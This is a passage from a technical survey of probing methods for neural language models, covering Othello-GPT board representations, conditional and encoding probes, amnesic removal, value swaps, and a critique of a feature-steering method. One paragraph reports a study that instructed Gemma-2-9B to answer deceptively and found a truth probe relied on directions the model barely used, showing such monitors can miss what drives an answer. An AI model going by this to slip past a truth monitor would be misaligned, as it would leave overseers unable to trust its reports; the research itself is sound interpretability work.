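The best-known case of a linear probe failing for this reason involves a small model that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and capture each other's discs by trapping them between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where players can move, and it never received the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, this rose only to 0.02%, so the model can't have relied on memorised games.

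Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probe's error was 20.4% at its best layer, not far below the 26.7% for a model with random weights. An MLP probe's error was 1.7%, compared with 25.4% for the random model. The MLP evidently couldn't recover the board from the random model's hidden states, so it must have relied on something Othello-GPT had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that if Othello-GPT represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

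In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
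| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

These figures are from Nanda and colleagues and differ slightly from the earlier ones for the first two probes. The linear probe did better with the new labels than the MLP did with the old ones.

The first linear probe failed because disc colour is an exclusive or (XOR) of features the model stores. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then m = c × t is 1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move. Colour is c = m × t, which is XOR written with 1 and −1. If the model stores m along one direction, that direction indicates black on half of the positions and white on the other half, so a linear probe for colour finds no consistent direction. An MLP probe can recover colour by combining m with t.

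The size of the error fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5%. The linear probe for colour had apparently learned which squares were occupied and little else. Predicting occupancy doesn't require a model of the game, because it depends only on which squares have appeared in the list of moves.

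*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives a reason why the model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. The rules for a legal move depend only on that distinction, so a model that predicts both players' moves can use a single set of rules if it ignores colour.

Both groups also edited the hidden states to change one square and counted the errors in the model's list of legal moves for the altered board. Without an edit, the list had 2.72 errors on average. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the hidden state by gradient descent until the MLP's output matches the new board, reduced this to 0.12. Adding a multiple of the linear probe's direction reduced it to 0.10. The model therefore uses the board representation that the MLP found, although calling it nonlinear was misleading. But this representation doesn't fully explain the model's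 play. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, perhaps because the model has a shortcut when few squares are empty.

Because the directions were linear, Nanda and colleagues could trace how the model computes whether a square is empty. They passed each move's embedding through the first layer's attention heads and compared the result with the direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. The heads pass on information about which moves have been played, and the probe's "empty" is close to "not played". The probe's accuracy at separating empty from occupied squares rose from 76.8% before the first attention step to 98.9% after it.

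### Choosing the right description

The same model thus looked nonlinear or linear depending on how researchers labelled the squares. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the squared distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call the encoding nonlinear, even though it is linear in squared distance, the quantity Newton's law uses.

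Huang and Raza's feature vector has a similar problem. Suppose a hidden state stores an adjective's strength as a single number along one direction, from 0.2 after "slightly" to 1.0 after "extremely". Their formula turns this number into low, medium and high features. If the four intensifiers are equally common, a linear probe reading that direction explains 99.9% of the variance in the high feature across adjectives, but less than 0.1% of the variance in the medium feature, which rises and then falls as strength increases. Adding a final sigmoid would hardly help, because its output can only rise or only fall as strength increases. If results were reported as one error per feature, the model would appear to encode high strength but not medium strength, even though it stores both as values of the same number.

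When a linear probe fails, a researcher should therefore try other descriptions of the feature before concluding that it is missing or nonlinear. But someone who tries enough descriptions may find one that works by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Othello-GPT result, because the error fell from 25% to 0.4% on games outside the training set and the edits worked as predicted. A researcher who tried hundreds of descriptions on a few hundred labelled words would need to confirm the chosen one on new words.

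### Heads and probes on the same data

An ordinary linear probe has separate weights for each feature, so fitting 65 features at once gives the same result as fitting 65 probes one by one. An MLP head can compute more functions than a linear probe, and it also has a middle layer that all the features share. Units learned for predicting taste can then help predict smell, which is useful when there are few labelled words. But because taste and smell are correlated, the head can predict both ratings reasonably well even if its shared units only detect whether a word relates to food.

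Some linear methods also share information across features. Partial least squares regression first compresses the hidden state into k weighted sums, then predicts every feature from them. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that this is mathematically close to an MLP. An MLP whose middle layer has k units and no nonlinear step is equivalent to reduced-rank regression, another linear method with the same kind of bottleneck. After they tuned k to avoid overfitting, partial least squares had an F1 score of 0.25 on the McRae norms and the MLP had 0.23, so the nonlinear step did not improve predictions for these features.

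The amount of data matters for both readers. With 768 entries per hidden state in BERT's base version and only 535 labelled words, even a linear probe can memorise its training words. Researchers usually prevent this with ridge regression, which minimises

Σ(s − w · h − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where the second term penalises large weights and α sets the size of the penalty. Tikhomirova and Wulff needed it for Qwen3-32B, whose hidden states have 5,120 entries, because each of their probes learned from about 3,200 words. Labels for Othello are free, and Nanda and colleagues could train on up to 3.5 million games, although their probes needed only about 100,000 examples.

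Whether the readout is linear is a separate choice from whether the model is frozen. Comparing a linear probe on a frozen model with an MLP head on a jointly trained one changes both, so it can't show which change caused a difference in results. Fitting a linear probe to the jointly trained model's hidden states would separate the two effects. If that probe performed as well as the MLP head, the features would at least lie along directions in the hidden states, whether or not joint training had put them there.

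### Human ratings in current models

Tables of word ratings suit reconstruction heads well because their features are real-valued and human-readable, and the ratings come from people rather than from the model or the researcher's rules.

In the broadest recent test, Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted ridge regressions to predict 58 word properties from every layer of ten frozen models, including Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. They obtained each word's hidden state in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 sentences containing the word. Giving the model context raised the R² of all 58 properties, typically by about 0.11. The 50-sentence average gave the best predictions, but the question came close with much less computation.

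The final layer never gave the best result for any combination of property and model, measured by how far R² exceeded its value for shuffled ratings. In decoder models, which generate text from left to right, fewer than 1% of the best results came from the last fifth of the layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the last layers reorganise information to predict the next token, and caution that a lower score there means the information is harder to read, not that it is gone. This matters for semantic fusion because its head reads only the final hidden states. In a text-only model, a head on a middle layer might find features that a head on the last layer would miss.

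The properties also followed a similar order across layers in different models. Usage statistics such as word frequency were most readable in early layers, and concreteness and emotional tone in later ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern for token identity, which linear probes recover least well in roughly the middle half of the network. A probe on a middle layer is therefore less able to predict a word's rating from the word's identity alone.

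In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) used an MLP with one hidden layer to predict 11 ratings of how strongly a word relates to the senses and parts of the body. They held out 15% of the 34,110 words for testing. Given BERT's vectors for isolated words, the MLP had an MSE of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.028 for the mean predictor, so it explained about 43% of the variance. Word2Vec, which predates transformers, did equally well. Averaging the ratings of the five words with the most similar Word2Vec vectors gave a slightly lower MSE of 0.015. Apparently, a model needs little more than information about which words occur together in text to predict these ratings.

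The errors were lowest for taste and smell and highest for sight and hearing, and Gupta and colleagues infer that word co-occurrence captures taste and smell well. To support that conclusion, the errors need to be compared with a baseline for each sense. Most words have almost no taste or smell, so predicting the mean rating for every word probably also gives the lowest errors for those senses. A second experiment supports this doubt. The researchers invented words such as "crilollering", chose the ones their model rated highly for each sense, and asked 281 students which fitted that sense best. The students' choices correlated with the model's ratings at 0.69 for hearing and 0.56 for sight, but not significantly for smell. The MLP couldn't have stored ratings for invented words, although it may have recognised parts of them.

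### The 65 Binder features

Binder and colleagues asked people to rate 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 features linked to brain systems, ranging from colour and shape to pleasantness. Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, predicted these ratings from each layer of BERT and three other models. They averaged each word's hidden states over 250 random sentences, then trained a separate network for each feature, using 20-fold cross-validation across the words. Each network had three hidden layers, so it could capture nonlinear relationships that a linear probe cannot.

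The larger version of BERT reached a mean R² of 0.679 at its best layer, and the larger of two GPT-2 models reached 0.616. Numberbatch, a set of fixed word vectors built partly from a human-made network of concepts, scored 0.646, so most of the accuracy doesn't require a transformer. Scores generally rose with depth and then fell. Most features were easiest to predict in BERT's later layers, but a few related to people, including face, speech and body, peaked in the middle layers.

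R² varied about eleven times as much between features as between models. It was about 0.8 for shape and 0.3 for slowness, and largely the same features were hard to predict across models. A low score might partly reflect the ratings, if people disagree about how slow a word is or if its slowness depends on the sentence.

Turton and colleagues tested the effect of context by replacing the random sentences with ten that matched the rated meaning, such as sentences using "arm" for the limb rather than the weapon. The larger BERT's score rose to 0.729. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much human ratings depend on context. For 323 pairs of a word and a Binder feature, the average rating was 3.23 for the word alone, 2.67 in a sentence written to weaken the association and 4.23 in one written to strengthen it. A table with one rating per word therefore gives the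 wrong target for many uses, and a probe that predicted the right ratings for those uses would be scored as making errors.

Kolling and colleagues made their own predictions by asking four open models for ratings, without reading the models' hidden states. The averaged answers correlated at 0.77 with the Binder ratings. This shows that the models can state such judgements, but it is different evidence from a probe's score, because a model could hold the information in readable form and still answer badly, or answer well using a process that no probe has found.

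### Three sets of norms, and what the scores mean

Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (*A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, 2023) compared the Binder ratings with the McRae norms and a larger table of the same kind, the Buchanan norms. They trained two probes, a partial least squares regression and an MLP, on BERT's averaged vectors for each word, then applied them to single occurrences. The McRae norms list separate features for each meaning of 20 words with two meanings, such as "hose" for watering and "hose" for leggings. The authors held these words out of training and tested how well the probes could rank the features of the right meaning from one sentence. A score of 1 means that every correct feature ranks above every wrong one. Both probes scored 0.50 on the McRae features. On the Buchanan features, the regression scored 0.42 and the MLP at most 0.33.

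These scores are probably too low, because the readers often predict true features that nobody listed, such as that a cat has teeth. In a larger test on about a million pairs of noun occurrences, Chronis and colleagues checked whether the predicted features were more alike when the words had closer dictionary meanings. The best correlations were 0.41 for McRae, 0.42 for Buchanan and 0.30 for Binder, compared with 0.41 for BERT's hidden states. So the predicted McRae and Buchanan features kept the distinctions between meanings found in BERT's hidden states, while the coarser Binder features lost some of them. Performance was better for concrete words than abstract ones.

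Herasimchyk and colleagues doubt that such scores reveal knowledge of particular features. When they used the McRae features as both input and target, partial least squares scored only 0.27, so BERT's 0.25 was already close to the method's limit. The limit is low mainly because 67% of the features each belong to only one noun, and no probe can learn a feature that appears only in the test set. When they gave each noun random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit or a building, the score fell only to 0.23.

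They also replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the feature's name. A linear probe predicted these meaningless numbers with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. They attribute the high correlation to the large number of ties. Another likely cause is that the measure compares features within a word, so a probe can do well by learning which features have long names and ignoring the word. Turton and colleagues' R² doesn't have this weakness, because it compares words within a feature, so predicting the same value for every word earns no credit.

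The predictions from BERT preserved 56% of each word's ten nearest neighbours in the Binder ratings, compared with 30% for the word-length numbers. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the probes recover which words are similar, not the properties that make them similar. A probe that places "mango" near other fruits will get its taste, smell and shape roughly right even if the model has no direction for any of them. Testing on held-out words doesn't rule this out, and neither does reporting an R² for each feature. A stricter test would fit and score the smell probe on foods alone, so that being a food no longer helps predict the smell rating.

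## Do the recovered features matter to the model's own computation?

A probe may predict smell with low error only because it detects foods. Researchers can test this by giving the probe the suspected correlate, in this case whether something is a food, as an extra input. To measure how much of the hidden state the smell information takes up, they can predict the hidden states from the features instead of the reverse. To test whether the model uses the information, they can change the feature inside the model and observe the output.

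### Controlling for a correlated feature

The simplest control is to train one probe on the hidden states and another on the correlate, such as word identity, and subtract the second score from the first. Pimentel and colleagues compute their gain this way. But subtraction can hide information that the hidden states contain and the correlate lacks. Suppose a text has two equally common tags, and the word alone determines the tag of 90 tokens in every 100. The hidden state encodes the tag of the other 10 and is zero everywhere else. A probe on the hidden states gets those 10 right and guesses the rest, so it scores 55%, while a probe on the words scores 95%. The difference is −40 points, even though the hidden states encode the 10 tags that the words don't determine.

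*Conditional probing* gives the word to both probes. If B is a vector for the word and h is the hidden state, the result is

score(B, h) − score(B, 0),

where the zeros keep the number of inputs the same. In the example this is 100% − 95%, or 5 points.

Conditional probing answers a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open about ELMo. With subtraction, a linear probe measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word in layer 1 and 0.16 bits in layer 2. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word already supplied. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that the input layer doesn't supply lasts much deeper into the network, although part of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. For named entities and sentiment, the control didn't change the pattern across layers.

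Huang and Raza's head needs the same correction. Its subtracted gain would be negative, but the hidden states could still contain information about an adjective's strength that the word itself doesn't provide. To test this, a researcher could fit one head on both the word and the hidden state and another on the word alone, then compare their R² for strength.

The result is harder to interpret when the probe is an MLP. Suppose the hidden state records only whether "not" comes before the adjective. An MLP that receives both the hidden state and the adjective can compute the phrase's polarity perfectly, but one that receives only the adjective can't determine it. Conditional probing would therefore indicate that the hidden state encodes polarity, when it encodes only the negation. A linear probe can't combine the two inputs this way, so it wouldn't lead to this mistake.

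The control also works only for correlates that the researcher thinks of. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Adding word identity controls for frequency, because a word determines its own frequency. But adding word identity would be useless for smell, because the word also determines its smell rating in the table, so the researcher would have to add whether the word names a food instead.

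### Predicting hidden states from features

*Beyond Decodability* reverses the direction of the probe. Its encoding probe takes features as input and uses ridge regression to predict the hidden state. The researchers first fit it with every feature, then remove one set of features and fit it again. The contribution of a set A is the rise in unexplained variance:

U(all features except A) − U(all features).

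The increase in U when a feature is removed from the encoding probe's inputs measures something different from decodability. Suppose a hidden state has 100 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and one of them is positive sentiment. A linear probe recovers sentiment perfectly, but removing sentiment from the encoding probe's inputs raises U by only 0.01.

When features are correlated, two sets can contain the same information. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, because the regression can use the other. The paper therefore also removes sets in pairs.

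Most of its experiments use wav2vec2, a model that computes a hidden state for each short frame of recorded speech. The researchers compared the base version, which learned from unlabelled audio, with versions fine-tuned to transcribe speech or identify speakers. They sampled about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of audiobooks and held out a fifth for testing. The features were 25 acoustic measurements (such as pitch and loudness), the probability of each phone (a speech sound), the speaker's identity, grammatical properties, and fastText vectors for the words.

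On the base model, ordinary linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%, each at its best layer and averaged over classes. These figures suggest that speaker identity is the more prominent feature. In the encoding probe, however, removing speaker identity raised U less than removing the acoustic features did at every layer, and less than removing the phonetic features did.

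The contrast was sharper in the speaker-tuned model. In the last four of its twelve layers, the full set of features explained most of the variance. Removing speaker identity raised U almost to 1, while removing the phones barely changed it. Linear probes still decoded phones from those layers better than the majority baseline. A linear probe can multiply a small signal by a large weight, so its accuracy depends on how clean the signal is, not on how much of the hidden state's variance it accounts for.

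The researchers also fitted the encoding probe to about 180,000 BERT tokens. Removing the fastText vectors raised U more than removing the grammatical features did, but removing the grammatical features still raised U when the vectors were kept. They conclude that syntax's correlation with words can't fully explain why it is decodable.

That is probably true, but the experiment leaves some doubt. FastText vectors don't fully capture word identity. A linear probe on them got only 62.8% of part-of-speech tags right, so the tags could be restoring facts about individual words that the regression failed to extract from the vectors. The grammatical set also includes each word's position in the sentence, and BERT adds a position vector to every token at its input. A cleaner test would leave out position and use one indicator variable per word. Any feature determined by the word would then be a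 weighted sum of the indicators, so it would contribute nothing beyond them.

The size of a feature set also affects its contribution. When the researchers compressed the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution in wav2vec2, and with 10 numbers they kept about 29%. The researchers therefore trust comparisons of one feature set across models more than rankings of different sets. Size does not explain the low contribution of speaker identity, however. The most common speaker accounts for about 0.4% of the frames, so there must be roughly 250 speakers or more, each with a separate input, yet these inputs together contributed less than a set of 25 acoustic measurements did. Shuffling a feature set instead of removing it, which keeps the number of inputs constant, gave nearly the same curves.

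The encoding probe is also linear, covers only the features that someone chose to include, and may miss structure that spans many frames. Its main limitation is that it is observational. A feature can explain much of the variance but have little influence on the model's computation, or the reverse, because later layers can multiply a small entry by large weights and a large entry by weights near zero.

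### Features a task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks keep information that is useless for their task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected nearly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. They trained networks on these pairs and on an equally large ordinary sample, then trained an MLP to predict tense from the resulting sentence vectors.

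For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the ordinary sample. The results were similarly close for subject number and object number (singular or plural). Memorised words can't explain this, because the words that carried the tested property differed between the probe's training and test sets.

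Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the word vectors from random values instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. But accuracy was still nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. The "c" was harder to detect in networks with fewer hidden units, although those networks did the main task equally well. A smaller network seems to have less capacity to encode irrelevant information.

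Nothing in these experiments rewarded the networks for keeping the useless feature. Joint training does reward a model for keeping features, so Huang and Raza's model could keep all 22 in its last hidden state even if none of them improves its next-token predictions.

The last hidden state h also has plenty of room for features that don't affect the predictions. If the output layer reads h directly, the score of token y is E_y · h, where E_y is the token's output vector. Moving h along a direction u doesn't change the predictions if E_y · u is the same for every token, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. With 40 tokens, at most 39 of these differences are independent. A subspace of at least 89 of the 128 dimensions therefore has no effect on the output, and joint training could store the 22 features there without changing any prediction. The features might still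 matter in earlier layers, but the head doesn't read those.

Language models usually have far more vocabulary tokens than hidden dimensions, so every hidden direction may affect the output at least slightly. Some directions can still have almost no effect. In Madsen and colleagues' model, the concept vectors feed directly into the output layer, so simple arithmetic shows how removing one would change each token's score.

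### Removing a feature

For an ordinary model, the direct test is to take the feature out and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They first trained a linear probe to predict a property such as part of speech. If the probe reads the direction w, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (w · h)w

removes everything along that direction. They trained a new probe on the altered hidden states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did no better than guessing the most common label, to within one percentage point. Finally, they passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

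Removing many directions will damage a model whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In the results below, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
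| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe for the start of a phrase was 85% accurate, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. BERT's last hidden states contain phrase boundaries, but its output layer doesn't seem to depend on them. By contrast, removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered performance by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5.

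Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence is thin. Removing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage. They found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the effect of removing that property, although six properties are too few to establish much.

When BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context without the coarse tags, its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. It often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" instead of "and", as one would expect from a model that had lost information about parts of speech.

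In a further control, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If the removal had taken out only the property, its labels should be enough to restore performance. Accuracy recovered fully for the coarse tags but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information too. The test is somewhat lenient, because the extra training can raise accuracy by 3 or 4 points by itself.

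A property removed from an earlier layer may reappear in later ones. When BERT's input included the word, removing the coarse tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. The procedure removes only information that a linear probe can find, and the later layers are nonlinear, so they can rebuild a property from what remains.

### Copies and collateral damage

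Many studies remove only the direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that this may not remove the feature. Suppose a hidden state stores the value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second entry. If the model reads the first entry, its output will degrade even though y is still available. If it reads the second, its output won't change even though it depends on y. So neither a change in output nor the lack of one shows whether the model needs the feature.

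Jiang tested this on small networks of several types, each with four layers and 128 dimensions. The networks learned to track whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd, to combine reorderings of three items, and to count how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks. On the bracket task, removing the direction lowered task accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe did as well as the old one.

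Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. On the first two tasks, removing a single direction had made the networks lose at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance. With repeated removal, they lost between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions made them lose at most 3.9%. In Mamba-2, a recurrent network, removing an average of 66 directions left a probe for even or odd at 52% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The network itself lost 97% of its accuracy above chance, so it clearly needed the information.

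Some results are less clear. In an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, removing 100 directions reduced performance on the same task by 96.5%, but a new probe was still 86% accurate. By Jiang's argument, this drop can't show that the LSTM needed the information the probe reads, because that information was still available after the removal. In one Mamba network, removing 23 directions left the probe at chance but did not reduce performance, so the network must have solved the task without linearly decodable information at that layer.

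The number of directions to remove depends on how they are chosen. Let c be the vector of covariances between each entry of h and the feature y. When c is zero, a linear probe trained with squared error can do no better than predict the mean of y. Removing the direction of c from h makes these covariances zero, so one direction per feature is enough. In the example with two copies, c points along (1, 1), and removing that direction turns (y, y) into (0, 0). For a set of categories, the directions to remove are the differences between the category averages. Twelve tags need at most 11 directions, not 264, and Huang and Raza's 22 features need at most 22 of 128.

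*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this method, called mean projection, and a related one, LEACE, with repeated removal. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than repeated removal, so the drop in performance couldn't be evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with the two newer methods. Models altered by the newer methods also recovered better when the researchers supplied the correct labels.

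Even the smallest removal can take out too much, because features are correlated. The direction of c for smell will partly be a direction for food, so removing it could damage the model's ability to recognise foods. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe still gave some weight to other features in a set-up designed to make it as easy as possible to learn only the target concept.

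Linear removal can also miss a feature entirely. The polarity of "not good" and "not bad" has zero covariance with both entries of the hidden state, so linear removal leaves the state unchanged. The experiment would show no effect even if a later layer depended completely on polarity.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and applied a linear probe for whether a statement is true. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, to compare which of 16,384 such directions the probe and the model each relied on. Only 12 of the 100 directions most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

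Removing 16 directions that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing random ones changed it on 1%. This comparison favours the shared directions, because the researchers selected them partly for their effect on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

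This may be partly because the ranking ignored how active each direction was. A direction can match the probe perfectly and still have no effect if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the 16 selected directions changed 17.6% of answers. Similarly, a linear head's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses unless one also examines what the hidden states contain.

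### Swapping a value

Instead of removing a feature, a researcher can replace its value with the value from another input. Take the sentence "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should be "locks". The researcher runs the model on this sentence and on one with a plural subject, and records the hidden state at the same position and layer in each. If u is the direction for the subject's number, scaled to length 1, then

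h′ = h + [(h_plural − h) · u]u

gives the first hidden state the plural value and leaves everything else in place. The model then finishes its computation from h′. If it uses this direction to choose the verb, it should now prefer "lock".

Swapping a feature's value is a more demanding test than removing the feature because a swap should cause a particular change in the output. Almost any damage can lower accuracy, but random damage is unlikely to turn "locks" into "lock" and leave the rest of the output unchanged. A swap also uses a value that the model itself produces, whereas removing grammatical number may leave a hidden state unlike anything the later layers have processed.

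Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT, using sentences like this one. They used probes to change the subject's number, so they didn't need a second sentence. They then used separate probes, trained on other data, to check whether the subject's number had changed and whether the number of the other noun, "keys", had stayed the same. Setting a new value was more reliable than removal at every layer, but no method was reliable at all layers. Nonlinear methods worked better in the early and middle layers, and linear ones in the later layers. The methods Canby and colleagues rated most reliable also changed BERT's choice of verb the most, which is some evidence that their checks measured the right thing.

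Researchers can also swap a token's whole hidden state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the count from the image patches that contained objects, but swapping those patches' hidden states had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly but the swaps changed the answer, probably because each patch held only local information that the model had not yet combined into a count. By the last layers, the patches contained the total, but attention no longer passed it to the token that produces the answer. A head attached where its error is lowest could therefore be reading a feature that the model no longer uses.

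### Why a flexible map can match any algorithm

The swaps described so far mostly follow fixed directions. If a feature isn't linear, a more flexible map seems natural. Researchers can convert the hidden state into new coordinates with a reversible neural network, swap one coordinate, and convert back. They use this to test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm, by making the same swap in the model and the algorithm and counting how often the outputs agree.

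Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative when the maps are unrestricted, because any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every possible output can be produced from some hidden state in each layer. It also assumes that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

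The earlier model with two entries shows how this can happen. It predicts an exclamation mark after "good", with or without "not". A roundabout algorithm could produce the same outputs by computing the phrase's polarity, combining polarity with negation to recover the adjective, and then predicting an exclamation mark if the adjective is "good". The map matches the two by relabeling the hidden state (h₁, h₂) as (polarity, negation). This relabeling is reversible because each of the four phrases has a different pair.

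Suppose the researcher takes "bad", whose new coordinates are (0, 0), and gives it the polarity of "not bad", which is 1. The result is (1, 0), which converts back to the hidden state for "good". The model and the algorithm both predict an exclamation mark. They also agree on every other swap, so the researcher would conclude from the test that the model uses polarity. But the map changed polarity by changing the adjective. If the researcher changes polarity by adding "not" instead, the model's prediction stays the same.

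A linear swap can't produce this false match. For the match to occur when starting from "bad", swapping in the polarity of "good" or of "not bad" would have to change the prediction, and swapping in the polarity of "not good" would have to leave it unchanged. But in a linear swap, the change from "not good" is the sum of the other two changes, so it would push the model even further towards the exclamation mark.

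Researchers have to learn the map from data, and Sutter and colleagues found this surprisingly easy. They tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which name is repeated and outputs the other. With a flexible map, the results of the swaps matched this algorithm perfectly even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With a linear map, agreement rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

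A flexible map can learn the algorithm from the swaps, much as a powerful probe can learn a control task. Changing the model's output using a large MLP head therefore does not by itself show that the model uses the feature. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and some features may be nonlinear.

Their results suggest that it is useful to repeat the experiment on an untrained model and to test the map on new words. The test on new words is useful because their map failed when the test sentences contained names it hadn't seen in training.

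## Can the aligned features be used to steer or monitor a model?

Training a model to encode named features could make it easier to control, because a person could set the same features they read instead of searching the hidden states for a direction that represents "positive". Huang and Raza make this argument for semantic fusion, where the features in the training loss are also the settings a user adjusts during generation. For example, to ask for an enthusiastic sentence, the user sets high positive sentiment to 0.95 and high strength to 0.9.

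### Semantic fusion's perfect score

Huang and Raza requested 200 sentences with a positive adjective and an exclamation mark, and 200 with a negative adjective and a question mark. All 400 sentences met the request, but the generator's rules guaranteed this, even for a model with random weights. The generator filled in a sentence template slot by slot, allowing only words that fitted each slot. It also excluded adjectives of the wrong polarity from the adjective slot and inserted the requested punctuation mark in the last slot regardless of the model's scores.

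They also measured how often the generator chose a new adjective, meaning one of the three in each polarity that the training sentences lack. It did so in 62% of the positive sentences and 43% of the negative ones, and Huang and Raza take the positive rate as a sign that the model learned the class and not just individual words. But the generator didn't sample from the model's probabilities alone. It used the mixture

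q = (1 − α)p + α/5,

where p is the model's probability for an adjective among the five of the requested polarity. For positive sentences α was 0.97, so the uniform part by itself selects a new adjective 0.97 × 3/5, or 58.2%, of the time. If the model had given all its probability to the new adjectives, the rate would have risen only to 61.2%. With 200 samples, a result of 62% is compatible with either extreme.

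The negative rate is lower than these settings should produce. With α at 0.85, the uniform part alone should give a rate of at least 51%, and a rate of 43% or less would occur by chance only about once in 70 experiments. The cutoff that Huang and Raza suggest as one cause can't have dropped any of the five adjectives. It drops the least likely words once the others account for 95% of the probability, and each adjective has a probability of at least 17%. Either the sample was unusual or the generator differed from its description.

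A gentler form of steering adds to the scores of suitable words without excluding the rest. The evidence for it is a few sample sentences. In two of the three sentences generated with strength set to 0.9, the intensifier was "moderately".

Huang and Raza's decoding procedure does not use the reconstruction head. The exclusions, score adjustments and mixture all act on the output layer's scores, and rules compute the features of the text so far. The head could have contributed only by shaping the hidden states during training.

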